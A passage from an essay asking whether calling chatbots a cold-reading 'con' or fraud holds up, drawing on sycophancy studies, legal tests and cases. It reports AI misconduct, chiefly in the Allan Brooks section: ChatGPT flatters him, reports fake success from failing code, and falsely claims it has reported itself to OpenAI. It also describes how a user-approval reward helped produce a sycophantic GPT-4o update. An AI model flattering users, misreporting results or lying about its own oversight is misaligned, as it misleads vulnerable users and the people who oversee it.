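| Belief that one was in the right (seven-point scale) | 2.04 points higher | 1.04 points higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends (seven-point scale) | 1.45 points lower | 0.49 points lower |
| Rated quality of the replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Its replies mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often, which may partly explain why people felt less need to make amends.

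Both experiments compared one chatbot with another, so some of the difference may come from the critical version making people doubt themselves. The participants also reported only what they meant to do, and the experiments didn't check whether they later apologised. Even so, people rated the chatbot that agreed with them higher when they had no other way to judge it. This is good evidence for Bjarnason's view that users' impressions are a poor guide.

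### The update that users liked

A developer that relies on users' approval can make the same mistake as its users. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

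During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and several other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, the new version's results on standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers thought it felt "slightly off". OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage, and it sided with the users.

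This comes close to Bjarnason's prediction of an unplanned cold reader, since rewarding users' approval helped to produce a sycophantic model that nobody at OpenAI had wanted. He also thought the fault was built into the product, but OpenAI noticed the problem over a weekend, began to restore the old version on 28 April and promised to test for sycophancy in future. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, the company also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That is probably a better guide than a thumbs-up, but cold reading can also produce long-term satisfaction, as it does in a psychic's regular clients.

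### Allan Brooks

On 6 May 2025, eight days after OpenAI began withdrawing the update, Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi after watching a video about it with his eight-year-old son. Brooks was a 47-year-old recruiter from outside Toronto who had never finished high school. *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, DT Next's reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that the conversation lasted 300 hours over three weeks.

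Brooks remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that ChatGPT told him he had "pierced the veil" after they had exchanged only 36 messages. When Brooks wondered whether numbers might change over time, ChatGPT developed the idea into a theory, named it chronoarithmics and offered to help him write it up. He named the chatbot Lawrence, after the British butler he and his friends had always joked he would hire when he got rich.

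The theory was as vague as a good cold reading. Nobody had defined what it meant for a number to "emerge" over time, so the idea could apply to almost anything, and over the next weeks ChatGPT applied it to shipping, encryption, astronomy and talking to animals. The Times showed some of the work to Terence Tao, who objected that it mixed the exact technical meanings of terms with looser ones. Brooks couldn't judge the mathematics, but he had told the chatbot that he always felt destined for something greater, and the claim that he had discovered new mathematics fitted that feeling. Believing the claim because it fitted him was subjective validation.

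Brooks had doubts and asked for a reality check more than 50 times, but ChatGPT reassured him every time. When he pointed out that he hadn't finished school, it replied that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education either. When he wanted proof, it wrote programs to test the theory on encryption. The programs were real at first, but when they made little progress, ChatGPT reported success anyway. It told him he could now break the codes that protect the world's payments, and that he had to warn people.

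Brooks wrote to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and dozens of specialists, but almost nobody answered. ChatGPT told him that his findings were too serious for people to reply, and that at least one security agency was probably watching him. Rhine had similarly treated bad scores as a sign of psychic power. Brooks began checking for a black van before leaving the house. He was hardly eating, and his older brother told him to snap out of it.

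Another chatbot, Google's Gemini, finally helped Brooks stop believing the theory. He had asked Gemini about it once before, and it had replied that if the theory were viable he would be a genius almost without precedent. On 24 May, realising that his earlier question had been leading, he started a new conversation, presented the claims as hypothetical and asked how likely they were to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that they were true at "approaching 0%". He then spent half an hour passing messages between the two chatbots until ChatGPT admitted that the results were fake.

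ChatGPT then assured Brooks that it had reported itself to OpenAI's staff, which was also untrue. *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes how Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, read this part of the transcript. Adler knew ChatGPT had no such function, but the messages were so insistent that he asked the company whether it had added one. He also ran OpenAI's safety tools on a stretch of more than 200 messages. By Milton's account, they classed 86 per cent of ChatGPT's messages as unwavering agreement and 91 per cent as flattering Brooks for being unique. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversation involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

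Unlike a typical cold reader's client, Brooks contributed far less of the conversation than ChatGPT did. He wrote about 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million, whereas the woman whom Hyman watched having her tea leaves read did three quarters of the talking. Brooks supplied the ambition and a few loose ideas, but ChatGPT supplied the formulas, the programs and the false results. A cold reader would have avoided such specific claims because a client might check them. Brooks took three weeks to discover that ChatGPT's claims were false because he couldn't read the code and relied on ChatGPT to test its own work.

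It is unclear how much of this was specific to Brooks. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the transcript saw signs of mania and thought his cannabis use was significant. Brooks disagreed about the cannabis, and his therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. The fault was not limited to ChatGPT. When the Times gave parts of the conversation to Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both continued it much as ChatGPT had. Gemini had given a sceptical answer in May because it received the whole story in the first message instead of step by step.

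Dohnány and others (*Nature Mental Health*, 2026) describe a feedback loop that would explain this. The chatbot's agreement strengthens the user's belief, which in turn makes the chatbot agree more strongly. They support the idea with computer simulations, which can show that such a loop is possible but not how many people it affects.

Brooks's case suggests that the psychic comparison can apply to mathematics too. A claim to have broken a code is very easy to check, because another person can encrypt a message and see whether the method recovers it. One cryptography expert sent Brooks some puzzles to try. When OpenAI's experimental model did well at the International Mathematical Olympiad two months later, other people had marked its solutions. Brooks had no such check on his mathematics until he asked Gemini.

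### Diagnosis

Researchers can score medical diagnoses as well as mathematics and code, because a diagnosis can be wrong however kindly the doctor delivers it. If models did well only in mathematics and code, critics could treat those subjects as a special case, as Marcus has suggested.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) describes a study that *Science* published on 22 October 2026. In simulated cases, Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, asked for more information, ordered tests and revised its diagnosis as results came in. It reached the expected diagnosis in 83 per cent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians did so in 36 per cent of cases with textbooks and online references, and 22 per cent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent.

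One of the cases in DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) shows the difference between a vague answer and a useful one. The patient had been falling over for months, bruised easily, and had weak legs, bleeding gums and loose teeth. GPT-5 on its own pursued a nerve disorder, ordered a string of tests and ended with an explanation that combined several causes, which DoNews complains amounted to saying nothing. MAI-DxO proposed scurvy, based on the patient's past gastric bypass and a diet with little fruit, and a vitamin C test confirmed it.

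MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors, one of whom argues against the diagnosis the others favour. The researchers added this role because GPT-5 and another OpenAI model, o3, sometimes stuck to their first impression. Agreeing too readily is therefore a problem in diagnosis as well, but there the designers could see it in the scores and design the system to counter it.

The physicians in the study worked alone, though in practice they would send many of these patients to a specialist. The journal's cases were already published, so some may have been in the model's training data, which makes the emergency cases a useful second set. Nobody has yet measured whether the system improves patients' health, though Microsoft is planning a hospital study. Despite these limits, a system that gave generic answers could not have named the right disease in four cases out of five, so the success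 extends beyond mathematics to at least one other field where the correct answers are known.

### Naming the author of a text

Some people have tested chatbots on something much closer to a psychic's claim to know a stranger from very little. In *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), Järviniemi gave Anthropic's model pieces of his own unpublished writing and asked who had written them. He had written the texts after the model's training data ended, and he switched off its memory of earlier conversations.

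| Text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Two short messages to friends, translated from Finnish | 12 of 30 |
| One of those messages alone, in Finnish | At most 4 of 30 |
| Essay about programming a card game, with the game's details removed | 6 of 6 |
| Unusual proof of Pythagoras's theorem, in Finnish | 5 of 6 |

On the two short messages, 17 of the 18 wrong answers named Kaj Sotala, another Finn who writes on the same online forum, LessWrong. The other gave the right surname but the first name Oliver. Opus had apparently worked out that the author was a Finn interested in testing AI, which the messages and the request more or less revealed, and then chose among the most likely candidates. When Järviniemi gave it a single bland sentence about a discussion with his mother, it most often guessed the well-known blogger Scott Alexander, much as a psychic might offer the name John because it is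 common.

Opus could also use style to identify a writer. Järviniemi kept trimming the end of an English essay until the model stopped recognising him, and its score fell from 6 of 12 to 0 of 12 when he removed one rather tangled sentence about feeling anxious. Rauno Arike, an Estonian researcher, repeated the experiment with three pairs of his own messages, and the model named him 1, 7 and 1 times out of ten. The pair that scored 7 mentioned a research programme he was connected with, so evidently much of the model's success depended on such clues.

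This is a small, informal test by a few people who have written a lot online. Thirty runs on the same messages measure how often the model gives the same answer, not how many people it can identify. Opus already had information about Järviniemi's mathematics contests, his doctorate in number theory and his forum posts, an advantage that a cold reader lacks. It could not have named Joan, who has published nothing. But a hot reader looks up a person whose name is on the appointment list, while Opus had to work out the name, and a wrong name such as "Kaj Sotala" could not count as a hit however generous Järviniemi was.

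The result weakens the claim that a chatbot's replies about a person must be generic. It does not rule out flattery, since anyone who can infer a lot about you from two messages can probably also guess what you would like to hear.

### From checkable tasks to open ones

Proofs, diagnoses and authors' names all have right answers that somebody can look up or check. There are two reasons to expect some of a model's ability on these questions to carry over to questions without such answers: the same parameters produce its proofs and its advice, and a lot of advice depends on facts. Somebody deciding whether to leave a job needs to know how the pension works, and a model that reasons accurately about pensions will give better advice than one that doesn't. But the decision also requires judging which option is better, and the evidence that models can do this well is much less encouraging.

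*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested that kind of judgement on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Models had to choose the proposal in each pair that experts had rated higher. The best model agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for humans. That is about 55 pairs, while guessing would get 46 on average and usually between 41 and 51. Because this was the best result from several models, it is only weak evidence that any of them could do better than guessing.

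Newer models did no better. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (Sarah Wang, November 2026) reports that two of them scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it, although its predecessor had already solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems. With only 92 pairs, a score slightly below chance probably reflects guessing rather than bad taste. But a model that good at mathematics would surely have beaten chance comfortably if mathematical skill brought this sort of judgement with it.

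In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) call this a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. They still describe the technology as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. The chasm probably exists because training for open-ended questions still depends largely on ratings, which have the faults that OpenAI found in April 2025. Part of it may come from measurement, because progress is harder to see where even experts disagree. But TASTE allows for that disagreement by including a human score, and the models fell well short of it.

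Models may not be equally good at choosing between research proposals and advising somebody about a marriage. Still, nothing here suggests that Joan's sister was too cautious when she let a famous proof barely raise her confidence in a model's legal advice. She could reasonably have more confidence in a model's diagnoses, but mainly because people have tested models on diagnosis.

Users' trust in a model may carry over from one subject to another much more easily than the model's ability does. Brooks had used ChatGPT for years for tasks such as finding recipes and drafting emails. The answers seemed right, so his trust grew. Milton cites researchers linked to King's College London who think that delusional episodes tend to start with a chatbot being useful for everyday tasks, before the conversation turns to something personal or philosophical.

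In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 people what mental abilities a language model had, then let them revise their decisions on a task after seeing the model's advice. People who credited the model with more intelligence took its advice much more readily, but those who credited it with more consciousness did not. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that impressive news makes people more trusting. But if it does, every famous theorem a model proves will lead some people to take a chatbot's word on questions where it is no better than before.

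### Two tests for a user

A reply can be agreeable or generic, and these faults need separate tests. Asking the same question with the opposite slant tests for agreement. Suppose Joan's sister sold their uncle's watch to help pay for his funeral, and Joan has stopped speaking to her. Joan asks a chatbot whether she is right to be angry. Then, in a new conversation, she poses as her sister and asks whether Joan is being unfair.

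Both versions must contain the same facts, because a good adviser would change the verdict if the facts changed. Joan should also switch off the chatbot's memory of past conversations, or it may recognise the story. If the chatbot supports whichever sister is asking, its support is no evidence about the quarrel. If it gives the same verdict both times, the verdict doesn't depend on who asked, though it could still be wrong. Brooks accidentally ran a version of this test when he asked Gemini a leading question and later a neutral one.

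To test whether the chatbot's advice is generic, Joan could have it judged by someone who doesn't know whom it was written for. She could ask two friends to put their own family quarrels to the same chatbot. Someone else would then remove the names and any details that merely repeat the question, such as the watch and the funeral. Another friend, who knows about all three quarrels, would try to match each piece of advice to the right person. Joan shouldn't be the judge, because the participants in Carlson's experiment couldn't even pick out their own questionnaire results.

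A single success means little, but four in a row would happen by luck only once in 81 tries. If the judge keeps failing, the chatbot is giving all three much the same advice, and Joan's is no more specific to her than a newsstand horoscope.

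## Whether "fraud" is the right word

If a chatbot gives Joan and her two friends much the same flattering advice, it is a poor adviser, but nobody has necessarily committed fraud. Fraud depends on what the seller said and knew, as well as how well the product works.

### What a court would ask

Massachusetts publishes a model instruction that judges can read to jurors in civil cases, *Intentional Misrepresentation or Fraud* (2024). The plaintiff, the person who is suing, must prove six things:

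1. The defendant made a false statement, which can include a misleading half-truth.
2. It concerned a fact that was important to the plaintiff's decision.
3. The defendant knew it was false, or was reckless about whether it was true.
4. The defendant intended the plaintiff to rely on it.
5. The plaintiff did rely on it, and it was reasonable to do so.
6. The plaintiff lost money as a result.

A statement is factual if someone could establish with certainty whether it is true. "This car has a brand new engine" is factual, while who makes the best pizza is a matter of opinion. But a seller who calls a car safe and reliable, knowing it needs thousands of dollars in repairs to run safely, has misrepresented a fact, even though the words sound like an opinion. A house seller who says the septic system works without adding that it is about to fail is telling a half-truth.

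The knowledge requirement for fraud is looser than most people would expect, which makes fraud rather hard to distinguish from carelessness. Jurors may find that a defendant was reckless despite believing the statement, if a little checking would have revealed the truth. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the defendant meant to deceive anyone, only that the defendant meant someone to rely on the statement. Justia's *CACI No. 1903. Negligent Misrepresentation* explains that California also has a separate claim for false statements that a person honestly believed without good reason.

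To see how fraud differs from its neighbours, imagine a company that sells lawyers a chatbot for finding earlier court cases.

| What the company says | What is going on | The usual name |
|---|---|---|
| "It never invents a case" | Careful tests found no invented cases, but the tests had a hidden fault | Error |
| Nothing about understanding | Some lawyers come to feel that the chatbot understands their clients | Illusion |
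| "The most brilliant colleague you'll ever have" | Everyone recognises this as sales talk | Exaggeration |
| "It never invents a case" | Nobody has tested it, and the sales team doesn't care | Bullshit, and perhaps fraud |
| "It never invents a case" | Tests found an invented case in one answer out of 20 | Fraud, if a lawyer reasonably relies on the claim and loses money |

The company makes the same claim in three of the rows, so we can't judge from the wording alone whether it committed fraud. Exaggeration is usually safe from a fraud claim, because Massachusetts jurors are told that it is unreasonable to rely on obvious "hype or sales talk". A lot of AI advertising would be safe for this reason, since it is too vague to be false.

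### Frankfurt's "bullshit"

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made "bullshit" a technical term for speech that is indifferent to truth. *Frankfurtian Bullshit 2.0* (Robison-Greene, 2025) explains that Frankfurt thought truth-tellers and liars both recognise that there is a truth to aim at or avoid, whereas a bullshitter ignores it. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt adds that bullshitters may not deceive us about the facts, but they do try to deceive us about what they are up to. For example, a student who bluffs through a seminar on a book she hasn't read may say several true things about it while hiding that she only wants to sound well read.

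Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, applied this idea to chatbots in 2024. They distinguish soft bullshit, which needs only indifference to truth, from hard bullshit, which also involves an attempt to mislead people about the speaker's aims. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind whether or not it has intentions. It can't intend to convey the truth if it has no intentions, and any it does have come from its design, which its developers chose in order to produce human-sounding text. The text may still be accurate more often than chance, as a good bluffer's claims are, because true sentences are often likely ones.

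Hicks and his colleagues are less sure about hard bullshit. They suggest that developers, by repeatedly selecting for humanlike text, gave ChatGPT the function of passing for a speaker with beliefs and purposes. They also reject the word "hallucination" for a chatbot's errors, because it implies that the program normally perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it. In their view, the same process produces both true and false sentences, so the output is bullshit even when it is right.

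"Bullshit" describes an invented court case much better than "cold reading" does, since bullshit can be as specific as you like. A correct proof alone also can't refute the charge of bullshit, because bullshit can be true.

The political theorist Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, objects that Frankfurt's concept was a moral one. Bullshitters do harm because they pursue some other motive at the expense of truth, whereas an actor rehearsing a script is also indifferent to truth but does nothing wrong. Routledge sees no such motive in a chatbot. He adds that a program can track truth indirectly, as a compass helps us find geographic north although it responds only to the Earth's magnetic field. The most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also makes the sentence true. One of his readers replied that a compass becomes erratic near the pole and can point south. This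 improves the analogy, because language models, though very reliable about *Romeo and Juliet*, are also less reliable about theorems that only a few specialists know.

The objection about motives is weaker than the one about the compass, because soft bullshit doesn't require a motive, and the people who sell or use a chatbot may have one. Training on checkable answers has strengthened the compass objection since Hicks and his colleagues wrote. If selecting for humanlike text can give a program the function of sounding human, then rewarding only correct answers can give it the function of being correct. It would be odd to call such a program indifferent to truth when it writes a proof. But training on human ratings rewards whatever people like, so "bullshit" is still a fair description of some of what chatbots tell people about their quarrels.

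Routledge prefers names for particular faults, and proposes "botsplaining" for confident but baseless explanations and "botlicking" for flattery. In a longer article, *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025), he argues that the blanket insult is counterproductive in education. The insult is also less useful than specific names to a customer, who needs to know which answers to distrust.

### Who would be the accused?

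A charge of fraud needs a defendant. ChatGPT falsely told Allan Brooks that he could break the codes protecting the world's payments, and he believed it. But a court can't hold a language model liable, because the law doesn't treat it as a person, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI knew what it was telling him. The company might be liable for a faulty product, but that is a different complaint.

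Companies are better candidates for the charge of fraud when they make their own claims. They write the advertisements and contracts, and their staff have seen the test results. Promoters also make claims, but many believe what they say. Kevin Weil's false announcement about the Erdős problems, for example, looks like a misunderstanding rather than a lie.

Bjarnason considers it "extraordinarily unlikely" that anyone in the industry created the illusion of intelligence on purpose, because he thinks the industry isn't good enough at software to have managed it. He believes that developers who knew little about the psychology of cold reading stumbled on its mechanism and then fooled themselves, as many psychics do. He calls many of the proposed uses of AI, rather than the models, "borderline fraudulent pseudoscience", but says he has no doubt that the people involved are sincere.

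Bjarnason's comparison is therefore mainly about how the illusion works, and much less about guilt. Yet he writes about a "con" and its "marks" throughout. He thinks it unfair to call psychics con artists if they have no profit motive. AI companies plainly have that motive, but on his account they have a different excuse because they believe in their own product. A con requires someone who knows the claims are false, so if he is right that nobody knew, it is fair to call what he describes an illusion, but not a con.

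Sincerity may not last, however. Bjarnason quotes an account of a science student who cast horoscopes for clients, who told him he was "amazingly accurate". He began to understand what he was doing only after a client was delighted with a horoscope he had cast completely wrong. Until then he was mistaken, but if he had understood what he was doing and still sold horoscopes as accurate, he would have been lying, even if the horoscopes and the clients' delight were the same.

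AI companies can lose the excuse of honest error in the same way. In early 2025, a developer might honestly have taken users' approval as a sign of good advice. OpenAI has since explained publicly how rewarding approval contributed to a sycophantic model. A developer who now advertised high user ratings as proof of sound advice would find it much harder to plead ignorance.

### Skill and honesty

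A competent doctor who sells a pill she knows is useless commits fraud, however many patients she has cured. Her skill may even help her sell it, because her patients have good reason to trust her.

A painting contractor tried to use good work as a defence in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kousisis et al. v. United States* (2025). Stamatios Kousisis and his company won contracts to restore a bridge and a railway station in Philadelphia. Part of the money had to go to a disadvantaged business, so Kousisis promised to buy about $6.4 million of supplies from one, but that business only passed along invoices and added a small fee. Pennsylvania's transportation department was satisfied with the painting, and the company made a gross profit of more than $20 million. The Court unanimously upheld the convictions for wire fraud (fraud using electronic communications). Under the federal law, prosecutors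 don't have to prove that the victim lost money or that the defendant intended a loss, although a plaintiff in a Massachusetts civil case must prove a loss.

The lie must be material, meaning important enough to the decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) describes Justice Neil Gorsuch's example of a babysitter who lies about her criminal record and then takes excellent care of the children. Gorsuch feared that the Court's reasoning would make her a federal criminal. The majority relied on the materiality requirement to exclude everyday lies, but didn't decide how strict it is. A lie might count if a reasonable person would think it important, or only if it concerned an essential part of the bargain. An AI company could face the same question if its chatbot worked well but the company had lied to customers about,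 for example, who could read their conversations.

A person who claims an ability they lack may be innocent of fraud if they believe the claim. *United States v. Ballard* (1944) concerned leaders of the "I Am" movement, who said they were divine messengers and could heal diseases that doctors considered incurable. The government charged them with mail fraud. The trial judge told the jurors not to consider whether these teachings were true, and to acquit if the defendants had "honestly and in good faith" believed them. The jury convicted, and the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that jurors shouldn't judge whether the doctrines were true.

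It did so to protect religious freedom, so a software company couldn't use the ruling to stop a court from examining whether its product works. Chief Justice Harlan Stone dissented even about the healers, arguing that if they claimed to have cured hundreds of people, the government should be allowed to prove that the cures never happened. Honest belief also wouldn't always protect an astrologer in a Massachusetts civil case, because jurors might decide that a simple check would have exposed the error. But an astrologer who sincerely believes in the charts, and has some reasonable excuse for doing so, lacks the knowledge that fraud requires.

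Whether language models have real ability and whether a company has committed fraud are therefore separate questions. The checked proofs refute the view that all claims made for language models are baseless, but they don't show that every product claim is true. A company whose model has proved a famous theorem could still sell a lie detector that it knows doesn't work.

### Active Listening

American regulators have recently acted against a false claim about an AI product. Cox Media Group, a radio and television broadcaster, sold a marketing service called Active Listening with two smaller firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works. The three companies told small businesses that the service used AI to pick up relevant conversations from smart devices and target ads at the people speaking.

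In complaints announced in May 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the service didn't listen to anybody. It said the firms bought email lists from data brokers and resold them at a large markup, and that the advertisements didn't reliably reach the areas customers had chosen. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Fines Cox Media Group Over Deceptive Ad Targeting Claims* (2026), the agency said the firms would have broken the law even if the service had worked as advertised.

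The FTC (2026) finalized the settlements on 27 August. Cox is to pay $880,000 and the other two firms $25,000 each, and The Desk (2026) reports that the money is meant to help customers recover some of what they spent. The firms settled charges of deception, so no court found that anyone had committed fraud. The FTC can also act against a deceptive claim without proving that the company knew it was false.

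If the allegations are true, this was very close to hot reading, because the firms obtained information beforehand and passed it off as the product of a remarkable power. But a sales pitch about AI was enough to mislead their customers, without an impressive conversation with a chatbot. The case is therefore evidence about marketing and reveals little about what language models can do.

### Keeping the word or dropping it

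The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna called their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They argue that "AI" is a marketing term for a collection of different technologies, and that hype about it helps companies sell poor products and justify replacing workers or making their jobs worse. "Con" here has the everyday sense of an industry profiting from overselling, which doesn't depend on proving what any one person knew.

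There is a good case for using the word this way. Companies have a strong incentive to overclaim, because investors and customers often pay before they can judge what a system does. The shared label "AI" also means that a success in one field can help sell products in another. A manager who has read about an AI system's work on the Riemann hypothesis may be more willing to buy "AI" that screens job applicants, even if the two systems have very little in common.

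Selective advertising can also come close to fraud in the legal sense. GPT-5.4, for example, was far better at solving Olympiad problems than at rejecting false research statements. Suppose a seller who knew both scores advertised only the Olympiad one to engineers who wanted a program to catch mistakes in their calculations. The advertisement would be accurate, but a jury could reasonably call it a half-truth because the seller left out the result that mattered most to the engineers.

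The case for dropping the word "fraud" is much stronger for the mathematical results. A psychic depends on concealing the method, and Joan would probably stop paying if the tarot reader explained it to her. Explaining how developers train a language model doesn't make its proofs less correct. Alpöge published the whole Riemann proof for anyone to check, and OpenAI promptly withdrew the faulty papers from its October release. OpenAI has kept most of its prompts secret, but people can look for mistakes in the proofs without them.

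Companies also warn users that chatbots make mistakes, which Bjarnason regards as a ready-made excuse. Massachusetts jurors may treat a disclaimer in a contract as some evidence in the seller's favour, but it doesn't settle the case. A published success rate on a particular task is a better warning than "This chatbot can make mistakes" because it tells customers more about when to expect a failure.

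"Fraud" is best kept for cases with an identifiable seller, a specific false claim and evidence of what the seller knew. It is the wrong word for language models in general, and using it may weaken the critics' better arguments. Someone who has heard that chatbots are a fraud, and then learns that the Riemann proof is correct, may stop listening to warnings about chatbots' advice.
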